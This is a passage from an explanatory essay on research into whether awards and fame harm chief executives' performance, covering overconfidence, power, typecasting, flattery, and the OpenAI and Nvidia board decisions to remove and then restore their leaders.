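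This hidden information could bias the result in either direction. If the judges could tell that a company was unusually well run, winners would have done better than their matches without the award, and the study understates the harm from awards. But judges may also be drawn to a dramatic success that is less likely to last, which would make the study overstate the harm. For example, two executives might both be 20 points above average, one with 10 points of skill and 10 of luck, and the other with 8 of skill and 12 of luck, mostly from one spectacular product. If the judges choose the second because the story is more exciting, the winner should then fall to 8 points above average and the match to 10, even if neither behaves differently. Matching on past results would not reveal the difference in luck, because both executives have the same past results.

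According to MIT Sloan Management Review, the researchers conceded that a trait such as charisma could make an executive attractive to the press, keen on outside activities and prone to more volatile performance. Malmendier added, with some irony, that the journals might simply be good at choosing people who were about to do badly.

The test of earnings forecasts is less open to this objection because it compares the same executives before and after an award, and a charismatic executive is charismatic at both times. But the judges may still have chosen some executives at a turning point. An executive who has just run out of easy ways to increase profit may look most impressive that year and start adjusting the accounts the next, with or without an award.

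Another limitation makes the effect of fame look smaller. The matched executives ran large companies with excellent recent results, so many were probably well known and widely praised too, and some may have won other awards. The study therefore measures the effect of one more award on an already prominent executive. The difference between a celebrity and an unknown executive could be much larger.

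The results also do not show that shareholders would be better off without awards. Executives, including those who never win, may work harder in the hope of winning one, and that benefit would come before the award. Malmendier and Tate say this makes the net effect hard to assess. Malmendier told MIT Sloan Management Review that the incentive is probably weaker for chief executives than for people lower down, who can still hope for promotion.

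### An old American sample

The main results come from American companies and awards given between 1992 and 2002, a period that includes the technology boom of the late 1990s and the crash that followed. About a quarter of the awards went to heads of companies in the computer, software and electronics industry group. The matched group had a similar share of such companies, so the crash does not make the comparison unfair. But judges may be especially likely to mistake luck for skill during a boom, so awards in calmer years might be followed by smaller declines.

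The press has also changed. Magazines with circulations of several hundred thousand gave most of the awards in the sample, and *Financial World* closed in 1997. A magazine award may add less to an executive's standing now that executives can build a following online. Results might also differ in countries where families or governments hold controlling stakes in companies, because they can remove a celebrated executive more easily than thousands of small shareholders can.

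Repeating the share-price test on newer awards would settle some of this, but no one seems to have done so. Many later papers cite Malmendier and Tate. The economics database RePEc has an incomplete list of them, and no title on it mentions a replication of the main result.

The closest later work, *Award-winning CEOs and corporate innovation* (Pham, Merkoulova and Veld, 2024), also compared award winners with matched executives, but measured innovation. It found no significant difference after awards from the media. In the second and third years after other awards, winners' companies produced significantly more patents, and other inventors cited those patents more. These findings are compatible with the earlier results, since a company can invent as much as before while its shares and profits fall, but they don't support the idea that winners generally get worse at their jobs.

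### The missing measure of overconfidence

Malmendier and Tate explain the decline of award winners by arguing that awards give executives more power, which some use for their own benefit. People often cite the decline as evidence that fame makes executives overconfident, but the study did not measure overconfidence. It covered share returns, profits, pay, books, board seats, golf handicaps and earnings announcements, and an executive with an accurate view of their own ability could produce every one of those results. Such an executive may still use an award to negotiate more pay or spend more afternoons playing golf.

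One finding, the adjustment of accounts to hit a forecast, fits overconfidence rather badly. Executives who believed in their superior ability would expect to make good profits anyway, so they would have less reason to adjust the accounts. Doing so suggests some awareness that the company is falling short. The finding does not rule out overconfidence, because an overconfident executive might still adjust the accounts to cover what they take to be a temporary dip.

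The same two researchers did measure overconfidence in their work on mergers, by how long executives held on to their stock options. Malmendier describes a second measure, based on whether the business press called an executive "confident" and "optimistic" or used words such as "cautious" and "practical". Applying the option measure to award winners and their matches, before and after each award, would directly test whether winning makes executives more overconfident. The press measure would be less suitable, because an award changes what journalists write about the winner even if the winner's confidence stays the same.

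Park's doctoral dissertation, *Superstar CEOs and Innovation* (2015), came closer to that test. It asked whether prestigious awards make chief executives complacent or free them to take a longer view. Park found that winners gained power and job security but did not become more overconfident, and that their companies became more innovative. If that result holds up, awards do change an executive's position, but the praise does not lead to overconfidence.

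## Other explanations for the decline, and what later studies of fame find

If Park is right that awards make chief executives more powerful but no more overconfident, any real decline after an award needs another explanation. An award could help executives take more pay and perks, distract them from the company, or tie them to a public role and to expectations they can't meet. Each of these would lead to disappointing results, as overconfidence would, so researchers can tell them apart only by looking at what else changes.

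Suppose an award-winning chief executive pays $1.3 billion for a company worth $1 billion. An overconfident executive believes the company will be worth $1.5 billion under their management. An executive with new power knows it is worth $1 billion, but wants the higher pay that comes with running a larger company and expects no objection from the board. A distracted executive is busy promoting a book and leaves the valuation to subordinates who want the deal. An executive famous for bold takeovers may feel obliged to make another, or need one to deliver the growth that investors now expect.

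| Explanation | What should change after an award | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence | The executive's forecasts become too optimistic, and they keep or buy more of the company's shares | Private forecasts stay accurate while decisions get worse |
| Power | Pay and perks rise, mostly where the board is weak | The executive accepts terms that cut their pay when results are poor |
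| Distraction | Outside work increases, and results recover when it ends | Winners who take on no outside work decline just as much |
| Role and expectations | The executive repeats what made them famous and takes risks when results threaten to disappoint | The executive changes course as readily as before |

Malmendier and Tate favour the power explanation, partly because results were worst at firms where shareholders had weak rights. But a weak board would also fail to stop an overconfident executive from overpaying, or a distracted one from joining five other boards. Poor governance makes most kinds of bad management more harmful, so the worse results at these firms don't show which kind occurred.

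Distraction should be easier to test than overconfidence, because outside work has start and end dates. If an executive joins three boards and leaves them two years later, the company's results should dip and then recover on roughly that schedule. The recovery would help distinguish distraction from overconfidence, which would not disappear when a directorship ended.

### Typecast by the press

*The shackles of ceo celebrity* (2018), a theoretical paper by Lovelace, Bundy, Hambrick and Pollock, argues that executives become celebrities by fitting a familiar type of character, not for their achievements in general. It describes four types, which Arizona State University illustrates with well-known executives:

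- Creators found or expand a company, and sometimes a whole industry. Journalists present them as visionaries who take risks, such as Bill Gates of Microsoft and Howard Schultz of Starbucks.
- Transformers save a company by seeing problems that others have missed. Examples are Jack Welch of General Electric and Indra Nooyi of PepsiCo.
- Rebels break their industry's conventions, as John Legere did at T-Mobile.
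- Saviours turn round a company in decline, and stories about them stress toughness and discipline. Lee Iacocca of Chrysler and Carlos Ghosn of Nissan both fit this type.

Executives then start to see themselves as the press portrays them, and other people expect them to keep acting that way. A saviour who became famous for cutting costs may later need to spend heavily on new products, but cut again because that fits the image better. Bundy told Arizona State University that executives who fail to live up to their image tend to exaggerate it: "You do what you did but in more extreme ways."

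The theory predicts that the pressure to stay in character will vary with how demanding the role is, how narcissistic the executive is, and how quickly fame arrived and how long it has lasted. It also predicts that a rigid strategy will do little harm while the company's situation stays the same, but serious harm when conditions change. One could test this by comparing award winners in industries that changed suddenly with winners in industries that did not. If typecasting causes the decline, winners in stable industries should do about as well as matched executives who did not win.

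In the 2004 model of press coverage, celebrity executives also keep the same strategy for too long, because they believe the praise. A typecast executive might instead know that the strategy has stopped working but feel unable to drop it. Researchers therefore can't tell overconfidence from typecasting by whether an executive persists, but they could use the executive's private forecasts. Bundy and his co-authors don't completely separate the two explanations, since they expect fame to make executives more confident and more inclined to trust their intuition.

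Bundy's example is Travis Kalanick, whose unrestrained methods attracted big investors to Uber before he lost his job over reports about the company's culture. The case shows how a celebrated style can become a liability, but it doesn't show that celebrity made Kalanick's behaviour more extreme, because he might have run Uber the same way if nobody had written about him.

Solomon and Bendickson, in *Generating Press, Bold Ideas, and Stubbornness*, argue that poor results and bad press make celebrity executives more committed to a failing strategy, because changing it would mean admitting a mistake. They cite a 2012 case study of an airline chief executive in New Zealand by Sinha, Inkson and Barker, who used media accounts of an acquisition. They concluded that he kept committing himself to a failing strategy to justify his earlier choices while appearing to be in control. But people who aren't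 famous also keep putting money into failing ventures, and one case can't show that fame made the problem worse.

### When investors and boards expect too much

High expectations could hurt a star's company even if the star's behaviour stays the same. If investors expect profits to grow by 20% and profits grow by 15%, the share price may fall even though 15% is an excellent result. Wade and colleagues call this harm the "burden of celebrity" and looked for it in data on 278 large American companies from 1992 to 1996.

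Investors at first welcomed the *Financial World* medals. From the day of the news to three days later, the winners' company shares gained between 0.5% and 0.7% more than expected, depending on the benchmark. Wade and colleagues also compared each company's yearly returns with its returns in other years. Returns were about 8 percentage points lower in a year when the chief executive won a medal, and about 11 points lower once they accounted for the previous year's return.

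They argue that this last step rules out regression to the mean. It probably removes some of that effect, but one year's return is a crude measure of the success that impressed the judges. If the judges chose executives who had done well for several years, some of the later fall could still be a return to average.

Return on equity, profit as a share of the money shareholders have in the company, did not change noticeably in the year after a medal. If investors had simply hoped for too much, one would expect the share price to fall without a fall in profits. However, Malmendier and Tate's winners also did no worse on profits than their matches until the second full year, and Wade and colleagues had too few years of data to look that far ahead. The share price may also have fallen because investors saw the executive making risky decisions that would reduce profits later.

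A medal raised the chief executive's pay that year by about 10%, and each medal from the previous five years added almost 5%. When return on equity was positive, past winners earned more than executives without medals whose companies did equally well, but they earned less when it was negative.

The pay penalty for losses doesn't fit the idea that award-winning chief executives use their fame to take whatever pay they like. Boards may blame stars more for losses because they gave them more credit for earlier profits. The penalty is mild overall, though, because return on equity was negative in only about one company-year in nine. Wade and colleagues found no similar penalty for poor share returns.

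Overconfidence might also explain the penalty if winners agree to riskier contracts. Suppose a board offers a choice between $5 million in fixed pay and $3 million plus a $4 million bonus for reaching a profit target. An executive who sees a 50% chance of reaching the target expects $5 million from either contract. One who sees a 90% chance expects $6.6 million from the contract with the bonus and chooses it. If the true chance is 50%, this executive takes on risk for no extra expected pay. Wade and colleagues suspect that both processes are at work, but they could not observe the negotiations between boards and executives.

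The pay of other senior managers also complicates the power explanation. Malmendier and Tate's winners got raises that their deputies did not share. But *The Impact of CEO Status Diffusion on the Economic Outcomes* (Graffin, Wade and colleagues, 2008), which used the *Financial World* contest, found that other senior managers did earn more when they worked for a high-status chief executive. Arizona State University reports that these managers also become more likely to get a chief executive's job elsewhere. If other companies want to hire a star's deputies, the board may have to pay more to keep them, and it may be raising the star's pay for the same reason. But a powerful chief executive could also be rewarding allies, and the higher pay alone doesn't show which is happening.

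### Do celebrities take more risks?

Overconfidence should lead executives to underestimate risks and therefore take more of them. Executives who mainly want to protect their fame would usually be careful, because they have more to lose than others. But they might gamble if they expect to disappoint people anyway.

Suppose investors will stop regarding an executive as a star if profits grow by less than 15%, and the existing business will deliver 14%. An acquisition is equally likely to raise growth to 17% or reduce it to 7%. On average it would reduce growth to 12%, which is bad for shareholders, but it is the executive's only chance of reaching 15%. If the existing business were going to deliver 16%, the same executive would not make the acquisition. The executive knows the odds in both cases, so neither decision is due to overconfidence.

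In *Performance deviations and acquisition premiums*, Cho, Arthurs and colleagues (2016) studied 392 acquisitions across 45 industries between 1988 and 2000. They found that celebrity chief executives generally paid smaller premiums than others, but paid larger ones when their companies had been doing much worse or much better than the industry average, especially if the executives had become celebrities recently.

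Poor results threaten a celebrity chief executive's standing, so a gamble may look attractive. Excellent results can have a similar effect by raising the standard for the next year. If profits grew by 25% last year and the existing business can deliver only 18% this year, even a very successful executive may feel pressure to add growth by buying other companies.

Overconfidence could explain why celebrity chief executives pay more for acquisitions after excellent results, and why the effect is strongest soon after they become famous. It doesn't easily explain why they usually pay less than other chief executives, or why they pay more after poor results, which should lower their confidence. The pressure of expectations explains the whole pattern better, although Cho and colleagues inferred that pressure from the deals.

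These results differ from Hayward and Hambrick's finding that recent press praise goes with higher premiums. Both findings may be right if journalists mostly praise executives whose companies are doing very well, since these executives are among the celebrities who pay more in Cho and colleagues' data. Award winners also tend to come from such companies, so many of them may not share celebrities' general tendency to pay less in the period just after an award.

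Kim and Lee found no general effect of celebrity on risk-taking by restaurant companies in *Restaurant celebrity chief executive officer and risk-taking* (2025). Celebrity chief executives did take more risks if they had come from outside the company, or if more of its restaurants were franchises. An outsider may have a mandate for change, and franchising may make expansion feel safer because franchisees supply much of the money. An average effect near zero can also hide opposite effects, with some celebrities becoming bolder and others more cautious.

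#### Celebrities who hold more cash

*High-profile leadership* (2025) links celebrity to caution. Among non-financial S&P 500 companies between 2005 and 2020, those with more famous chief executives held more cash. The study argues that celebrities want the protection cash provides in a bad year because they have more to lose in pay and career prospects. The link was stronger where technology was changing quickly and weaker when the economy was growing faster, which also fits this explanation.

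The study's measure of celebrity combined media presence with the executive's time in the job, whether the executive came from inside or outside the company, and the company's performance relative to its industry. A company that does better than its competitors tends to accumulate cash whoever runs it, so some of the link between celebrity and cash may reflect good results rather than fame.

Saving cash isn't clear evidence of caution either, because an overconfident executive may also do it to avoid paying for investments with shares they think are underpriced. To tell caution from overconfidence, one would have to see what the celebrity executives later did with the money.

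#### A risky change that paid off

Celebrity chief executives seem to have taken more risks in China, with better results. Wang, Shao and colleagues (2023), in *Celebrity CEOs, digital transformation and firm performance in China*, studied companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen between 2017 and 2021. Companies run by award-winning chief executives did more to rebuild their operations around digital technology, and this improved their performance. Such projects are expensive and slow to produce returns, and the paper cites failure rates of up to 90%.

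Because the projects improved performance, Wang and colleagues conclude that the executives were responding to pressure for results, not seeking publicity. That doesn't follow, since an executive who wants publicity can still choose a project that works. The projects may also have been less risky than they seem, because the Chinese government was promoting digital transformation with subsidies and tax cuts.

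In China, celebrity chief executives had less effect on digital transformation where controlling shareholders and institutional investors held larger stakes. Malmendier and Tate also found smaller effects where shareholders had more power, but they thought those shareholders were protecting companies from harm. The Chinese shareholders seem to have held back a change that was good for the company. If fame leads executives to act more freely, strong owners will prevent some of their good decisions as well as some of their bad ones.

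### Award winners with careful accounts

Koh (2011), in *Value or Glamour?*, reached almost the opposite conclusion from Malmendier and Tate. Solomon and Bendickson report that Koh studied 189 chief executives between 1987 and 2003 and used high-profile awards to identify celebrities. The celebrities' companies used conservative accounting, managed earnings less and performed strongly over the long term after the executive's first award.

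The findings on performance may be compatible. Winners' companies can still perform well above average while falling behind those of equally successful executives who did not win, and Malmendier and Tate's matched comparison measures only how winners compare with those executives. The findings on accounting are harder to reconcile, because Malmendier and Tate found that executives more often hit forecasts exactly even after a first award. But the increase was much larger after a fourth award, so a study that concentrates on first awards might miss most of the problem. A company can also be conservative in its accounting overall and still occasionally adjust earnings by a cent a share.

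Comparisons between celebrity chief executives and others are harder to interpret because companies don't choose their chief executives at random. HKUST's *CEO reputation and earnings quality* (2010) describes research on about 2,000 company-years from the S&P 500 between 1992 and 2001, in which executives' reputation was measured by their press coverage. Companies with poor-quality earnings figures were more likely to hire a chief executive with a strong reputation, and there was some evidence that the new executive improved the quality of those figures.

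A researcher who looked at such companies soon after the appointment would find famous executives and bad accounts together, and might wrongly conclude that fame had caused the bad accounts. Malmendier and Tate's before-and-after comparison of earnings announcements avoids much of this problem. But Koh's results and the HKUST research both suggest that some famous executives deserve their good reputations, which none of the explanations for a decline would predict.

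### How an award can change the losers

Comparing winners with losers assumes that the award changes only the winners, but it may also affect their competitors. *Competing with Superstars*, by Ammann, Horsch and Oesch, studies those competitors. Executives who lose to a rival might work harder or copy whatever seems to have won the rival the award.

Suppose an award winner and a matched executive would both have earned a return of 10% without the award. After the award, the winner still earns 10%, but the other executive, disappointed at losing, works harder and earns 13%. The winner is then three points behind, although the award did not lower the winner's return and helped the other company's shareholders.

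The comparison could also understate the harm done by the award. If the disappointed executive makes a bad acquisition to attract attention and earns 7%, and the award causes the winner to slip to 7% as well, the comparison shows no effect even though both companies are worse off.

This problem may be serious in Malmendier and Tate's study because they chose matched executives who had looked likely to win. Those executives probably had the best chance of winning the following year, and so the most reason to respond. A larger sample wouldn't help, since the responses would still affect the average. Separating the matched executives who compete with the winner from those in unrelated industries would work better. If only the competitors pulled ahead of the winners, rivalry would likely explain the gap.

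### Mathematicians after the Fields Medal

The Fields Medal, the most prestigious award in mathematics, allows a clearer comparison between winners and people who nearly won. In *Prizes and Productivity*, Borjas and Doran (2013) compared 47 medalists with 43 contenders who had done similarly admired work but never won.

The Fields Medal rules exclude some great mathematicians for arbitrary reasons. Since 1950, a committee has given between two and four medals every four years, and only to people who have not turned 40 before the start of the award year. Oded Schramm missed the age limit for the 2002 medal by about three weeks, and would almost certainly have won otherwise, according to his *New York Times* obituary. Wendelin Werner, a younger mathematician who worked with Schramm on follow-up research, won in 2006.

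To find the contenders, Borjas and Doran started with winners of six other major prizes in mathematics. They kept those whose work from the years when they were eligible for the Fields Medal had an above-median rate of citations. They then measured:

effect of the medal = change in medalists' output − change in contenders' output

For contenders, the change was measured from the years before their last chance to win to the years after it. The calculation also adjusted for age, calendar year and lasting differences between individuals.

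Between the ages of 20 and 39, winners and contenders both published about 3.4 papers a year. After the medal, winners published between 0.9 and 1.4 fewer papers a year than expected from their own earlier output and the contenders' later output, a fall of roughly 20%. They also took on slightly fewer doctoral students. Their chance of publishing anything in a given year fell by about 12 percentage points relative to the contenders, and their chance of producing exceptionally cited work by about 16 points.

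Regression to the mean probably doesn't explain the decline, because the contenders had been just as productive as the winners. If the committee could tell which candidates had the most promising work ahead of them, the study would underestimate the effect of winning.

One weakness is that some contenders entered the sample by winning the Abel or Wolf Prize, which usually comes late in a career. Mathematicians who stay productive may be more likely to win those prizes, so including them could make the medalists look worse by comparison. Borjas and Doran got similar results when they excluded everyone who had won either prize.

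#### Moving to new subjects

About half of the fall in output came from medalists moving to subjects they had not worked on before. Borjas and Doran could follow these moves because the American Mathematical Society sorts papers into 73 fields. Medalists and contenders changed fields at similar rates before the award, but medalists changed much more often afterwards, sometimes leaving pure mathematics. A paper in an unfamiliar field takes longer to write, so the medalists published less.

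Borjas and Doran attribute the medalists' decline to the freedom that winning brings. The prize is worth only about $15,000, but it leads to job offers, research money and a secure reputation. Medalists can then take more leisure or work on riskier subjects that interest them. The study didn't measure how medalists spent their time, so its data can't show how much of the remaining fall came from leisure and how much from other demands on a famous mathematician.

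Some of the lost output may have been published where the study didn't count it. The database covers mathematics, and its citation counts come from a limited set of mainly mathematical journals. A medalist who wrote an influential paper in biology might therefore appear to have become less productive, and the measured fall in citations may partly reflect medalists writing for readers outside mathematics.

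These winners became more likely to try something new, which is the opposite of what typecasting predicts. Perhaps that is because tenured mathematicians have no investors who expect more of the same. The moves could also be a sign of overconfidence if medalists expected their talent to carry over easily to other subjects, like the venture capitalists in Xu's thesis who invested outside their expertise. But medalists might equally have known that progress would be slow and decided that the new subject was worth it.

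Winning a prize doesn't always reduce output. Borjas and Doran cite a 2013 study by Chan and colleagues, which found that economists became more productive after winning the John Bates Clark Medal. Borjas and Doran suggest that an economics committee can more easily recognise a research programme that will keep producing good papers, whereas a mathematics committee can't know whether someone will solve a famous problem until there is a proof to check. If they are right, the economists' later productivity shows that the committee chose well but is weak evidence of how the medal affected them.

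### Which explanation each finding favours

Pressure from expectations has the most support in the later studies of executives. Overconfidence has less support, partly because none of these studies measured what the executives believed. The explanations can also combine, since an executive might gain power from an award and then use that power to take risks that seem necessary to meet the new expectations.

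| Finding | What it favours | What it counts against |
|---|---|---|
| Malmendier and Tate: pay rises, and results are worst where shareholders are weak | Power | Nothing clearly, since weak boards also fail to stop other mistakes |
| Wade and colleagues: shares fall, but profits hold for a year | Inflated expectations | Immediate damage from overconfidence or distraction |
| Wade and colleagues: past winners earn less when return on equity is negative | Inflated expectations, or overconfidence about pay contracts | Unlimited power over pay |
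| Graffin and colleagues: deputies of high-status executives earn more | Competition for talent, or power shared with allies | A chief executive who takes all the gains |
| Cho and colleagues: premiums are usually smaller, but larger after unusual results | Pressure from expectations | Overconfidence as a general effect of fame |
| *Restaurant celebrity chief executive officer and risk-taking*: no general effect | None of the four | A general rise in risk-taking |
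| *High-profile leadership*: celebrities hold more cash | Fear of losing status | Recklessness, though only weakly |
| Wang and colleagues: celebrities push digital projects that pay off | Pressure from expectations | The idea that fame always leads to worse decisions |
| Koh: careful accounts and strong results after a first award | None of the four | A general decline after awards |
| Borjas and Doran: medalists publish less and change subjects | Distraction, or greater freedom | Typecasting, at least among mathematicians |

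## How fame protects a leader from correction

An overconfident chief executive should eventually learn from bad results. If they don't, colleagues can object and the board can replace them. Fame weakens all three safeguards. A star has more past successes to cite when explaining away a failure, colleagues gain more by flattering a star, and the board risks more by removing one. A mistaken belief can then last for years, even if fame didn't create it.

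### Flattery comes mostly from outside the company

People who deal with chief executives often exaggerate their praise, and many will admit it in a survey. For *Set Up for a Fall* (2011), Park, Westphal and Stern began in January 2001 by surveying the chief executives of 1,350 American public companies with sales above $100 million. They also surveyed the directors who sat on boards with these executives and the senior managers who had talked to them that year. The final sample had 451 chief executives and 3,135 colleagues.

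Over the previous year, colleagues had exaggerated compliments about the executive's insight into strategy an average of 3.64 times, and had expressed agreement with the executive's views on strategy an average of 3.31 times without fully sharing them. The executives' own counts of the compliments they had received were similar. In an interview, one manager recalled praising a chief executive for leading a company through a difficult period without mentioning that the whole industry was improving, which might have been the main reason for the recovery.

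The executives rated their own strategic judgment and leadership against those of other chief executives, on a scale from "well below average" to "perhaps the best". Their colleagues rated them on the same scale, and Park et al. treated the gap between the two ratings as overconfidence. This measure is close to what Moore and Healy call overplacement, although it assumes that the colleagues' ratings were accurate.

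Executives with higher status, measured by board seats, elite education and club memberships, received more flattery, especially from people with less status. Executives who were flattered more also overrated themselves more. The correlation was 0.24, so flattery accounted for only about 6% of the variation in how much they overrated themselves.

In one study, chief executives usually changed strategy when their companies did worse than competitors, but those who overrated themselves changed it less over the next two years. The researchers measured strategy by spending on things like advertising, research and equipment, and by how widely the company had diversified. Companies that kept their strategies also tended to keep performing poorly.

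To check whether these executives had always been overconfident and simply attracted praise, the researchers allowed for the earlier overconfidence of the 313 who had also rated themselves a year before. The results held, even after allowing for narcissism. The study therefore comes closer than the research on press coverage to showing that praise changes what executives believe. But nobody assigned the flattery at random, so another event that year, such as a successful product launch, could have increased both the praise and the confidence.

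In this study, most of the flatterers were managers and directors at other companies, not the timid subordinates usually imagined hiding bad news from the boss. Flattered executives heard about problems as often as anyone else, so they seem to have had the information they needed and still kept their strategies.

Chief executives presumably know that people want favours from them, but they may still believe the compliments. Park and colleagues cite research showing that people easily recognise flattery of others but are less suspicious of praise for themselves. Experienced managers also disguise their flattery, for example by asking for advice. Repetition makes a compliment more convincing, even when it adds no information. If five directors praise a strategy because each wants help getting another board seat, their praise gives the executive no new evidence that the strategy works.

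The study also offers evidence on the theory that executives believe their own press. Executives with more favourable coverage were less likely to change strategy after poor results, but this link disappeared once the researchers accounted for flattery. They suggest that executives respect other business leaders' opinions more than journalists'. Coverage could still lead to overconfidence indirectly by attracting flatterers, and accounting for flattery would hide that effect. If so, an executive could dismiss a magazine profile as nonsense and still become overconfident because colleagues who read it became more flattering.

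Flattery did not protect these executives indefinitely. At poorly performing companies, an increase of one standard deviation in flattery made eventual dismissal 64% more likely. If 10% of such executives would otherwise lose their jobs, about 16% of the more flattered ones would. The researchers attribute this to executives keeping their strategies for too long. They excluded anyone who left within three years of the first survey, so the figure doesn't cover quick dismissals.

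### Explaining away mistakes

Executives can also fail to learn from mistakes that are public and measurable. Chen, Crossland and Luo (2015), in *Making the same mistake all over again*, studied what chief executives did after their earnings forecasts proved wrong. The sample covered more than 300 chief executives over 15 years, according to Chen's summary in INSEAD Knowledge, *Can Your Firm Afford an Overconfident CEO?* The researchers measured overconfidence in three ways: how the media portrayed the executives, whether they held on to valuable stock options, and how successful they had recently been.

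More overconfident executives improved their forecasts significantly less after errors, although the summary gives no figure for the difference. The pattern was stronger for forecasts made long before the end of the financial year. An early forecast leaves more time for outside events, which an executive can blame if the forecast fails.

Suppose two executives both forecast earnings of $1.00 a share and their companies earn $0.80. One concludes that they were too optimistic and lowers the next forecast. The other blames a strike at a supplier and keeps forecasting the same way. If optimism caused most of the miss, the second executive will probably make a similar error next year.

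Part of the difference may come from which executives kept forecasting. Those with little overconfidence were more likely to stop after a large error. If the worst forecasters in that group dropped out, the rest would seem to have learned more than they did.

Explaining away failures can do as much damage as taking too much credit for successes. In the earlier example of executives learning about their own ability, each success should multiply the odds of having high ability by 1.4 and each failure by 0.6. Suppose a low-ability executive weighs successes correctly but dismisses half of all failures as bad luck. On average, one success and one failure then multiply the odds by:

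1.4 × 0.6^0.5 ≈ 1.08

The result is more than one, so the executive slowly becomes more confident of having high ability, even though the record suggests the opposite. In this example, dismissing just over a third of failures is enough to keep the executive from ever learning the truth. Nobody has measured what share of failures real chief executives dismiss.

### When removing the leader costs more than the mistake

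A board can see that a chief executive is wrong and still have good reason to keep them. Suppose a mistaken strategy will cost a company $5 billion. Replacing an ordinary chief executive would cost $2 billion in disruption, so the board should replace them. Replacing a celebrated one would cost $15 billion, because investors would sell and senior staff would leave. The board should tolerate that chief executive's strategy, and any other mistake that costs less than $15 billion.

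The $15 billion may be a fair estimate of what the executive is worth, or it may reflect an exaggerated reputation, but the directors face much the same loss either way. That loss is immediate and public, while the cost of a bad strategy may build up over several years and be hard to separate from losses with other causes. Two boards in the AI industry have faced this problem in recent years, and both eventually took the leader back.

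#### OpenAI in November 2023

OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, its largest investor, unless the directors resigned and reinstated him. *Nvidia's board ousted Jensen Huang for a "lack of candor"* (Sonnenfeld, Henriques and Tian, 2026) describes how this pressure restored Altman within days and forced out most of the directors who had dismissed him.

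OpenAI's directors controlled a nonprofit and owed their duty to its mission, so unlike most boards they did not have to put investors' returns first. They could legally dismiss Sam Altman, but if nearly all the staff had quit, the board would have had very little to govern.

The letter in which OpenAI employees called for Sam Altman's return is evidence that he was hard to replace, but they may have had several reasons for signing it. They may have known his ability better than outsiders did. Many also had a financial stake in the company, and refusing would have been awkward when almost everyone else had signed.

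The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the OpenAI board's dismissal of Sam Altman, and OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024. The firm attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust between Altman and the board, not to concerns about product safety or the company's finances. It concluded that the directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. It also found that the directors had moved quickly, without a full inquiry or advance notice to important stakeholders. A slower process might have won them more support or given Altman's allies more time to organise.

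The board had complained about candour, which is different from overconfidence. A leader can withhold information from directors and still judge the business well, and an overconfident leader can be open with them.

#### Nvidia in November 2026

Jensen Huang co-founded Nvidia and led it for 33 years. On 8 November 2026, after press reports about his personal relationships and their possible bearing on national security, the board opened an investigation and said it had confidence in him. *Nvidia Shuts Door on Jensen Huang Comeback* (Hanson, 2026) reports that the board accepted his resignation three days later and announced it on 12 November.

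Nvidia's shares fell more than 14% when trading opened that day, then recovered to a loss of about 7% (Tangermann, *It's a Really, Really Bad Day for Nvidia*, 2026). *Nvidia Shares Tumble 13% After CEO Jensen Huang Resigns* (AFP, 2026) put the loss in market value that week at about $800 billion. Over the five trading days to 13 November, the shares fell 12.75% while the S&P 500 and Nasdaq indexes rose (EconoTimes, *NVIDIA Shares Slide 12.75% During CEO Transition as Indexes Rise*, 2026).

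On 17 November Huang offered to return. That evening the chairman, Harvey Jones, told analysts that the board had unanimously accepted his resignation and "does not intend to reinstate Jensen as CEO". Jones said Huang had resigned voluntarily after disclosing behaviour inconsistent with the company's code of conduct, but Sonnenfeld and colleagues say the board had pressured him to leave. The board had also hired a search firm to find a successor, according to The Hitavada's *Hours after Huang offers to return, Nvidia chair says no plan* (2026). Nvidia announced record quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion the same day, so investors had to respond to both the refusal and the results.

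Six days later, on 23 November, the board voted unanimously to reinstate Huang while a committee of independent directors was still investigating. In *'I can't wait to get back to work'*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that meetings with Huang had satisfied the directors about his candour and ability to lead. They also said that information from senior levels of the US government had made them confident that his return posed no national security risk.

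*Nvidia's board made a U-turn on Jensen Huang* (Business Standard, 2026) describes pressure on the board from President Donald Trump, investors and employees. Trump claimed some of the credit for Huang's reinstatement (Huamani and Madhani, 2026, *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*). Nvidia's shares jumped 31% during trading on the day Huang returned, adding nearly $1 trillion to the company's value (Hilotin, 2026, *Nvidia stock surges 31% as Jensen Huang returns as CEO*).

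Shares that have fallen by 12.75% need to rise by only 14.6% to recover, so the rest of the 31% jump must reflect further falls after 13 November, other good news, or both. The jump is therefore an unreliable measure of the value investors put on Huang. The government's assurance about national security was itself good news for a company that depends on export licences. Investors may also have expected the company to have an easier time with the White House with Huang in charge.

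The jump could also understate Huang's value if investors had partly expected his return, as they do with serial acquirers' deals. If they had thought his return 25% likely, the full difference between having him and not having him would be 31% ÷ 0.75, or about 41% of the earlier share price.

Nvidia's board might have hesitated to replace Huang even if investors did not think he was irreplaceable. A gain of nearly $1 trillion from a 31% rise implies that Nvidia was worth a little over $3 trillion beforehand. If Huang made the company even 1% more valuable than the next-best candidate would, keeping him would be worth more than $30 billion to shareholders.

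### Was Nvidia's board right to reverse itself?

Governance experts disagreed about the board's decision to reinstate Huang. In *Incompetent or pragmatic?* by Forlini and Kahn (2026), the Harvard law professor Jesse Fried defends it, saying that a board's job is to create long-term value for shareholders and that the market's reaction suggested this board had served them well. Jeff Christian, who runs an executive search firm, thought Huang's absence was harming the company more than his reinstatement would.

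Umesh Ramakrishnan of the search firm Kingsley Gate said Nvidia's directors had advertised their incompetence by reversing their biggest decision within six days. Experts quoted in CBS News' *Huang's return as Nvidia CEO raises questions about its board, experts said* (2026) thought the reversal damaged the board's credibility and raised doubts about its commitment to enforcing company rules. Sonnenfeld and colleagues objected that the directors had acted before their investigators finished. They also argued that removals over personal conduct usually last, citing the removals of Mark Hurd at HP in 2010 and Harry Stonecipher at Boeing in 2005.

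Fried's argument depends on how well investors can judge a famous executive within a few hours. They have sometimes judged badly. Malmendier and Tate found that share prices barely reacted when chief executives won awards, although the winners' companies later fell behind. But investors may well have been right about Huang. They had years of results to go on, and revenue in his last full quarter before resigning was about twice its level a year earlier.

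The critics' argument also has a weakness, because directors who realise they have made a mistake should correct it, even if they look foolish. Refusing to do so just to seem firm would repeat the error of an executive who sticks with a failing strategy to avoid admitting it was wrong. The critics' objection to the timing is stronger, because waiting for the investigators would have given the board more of the facts, although another few weeks without a permanent chief executive might have harmed the company.

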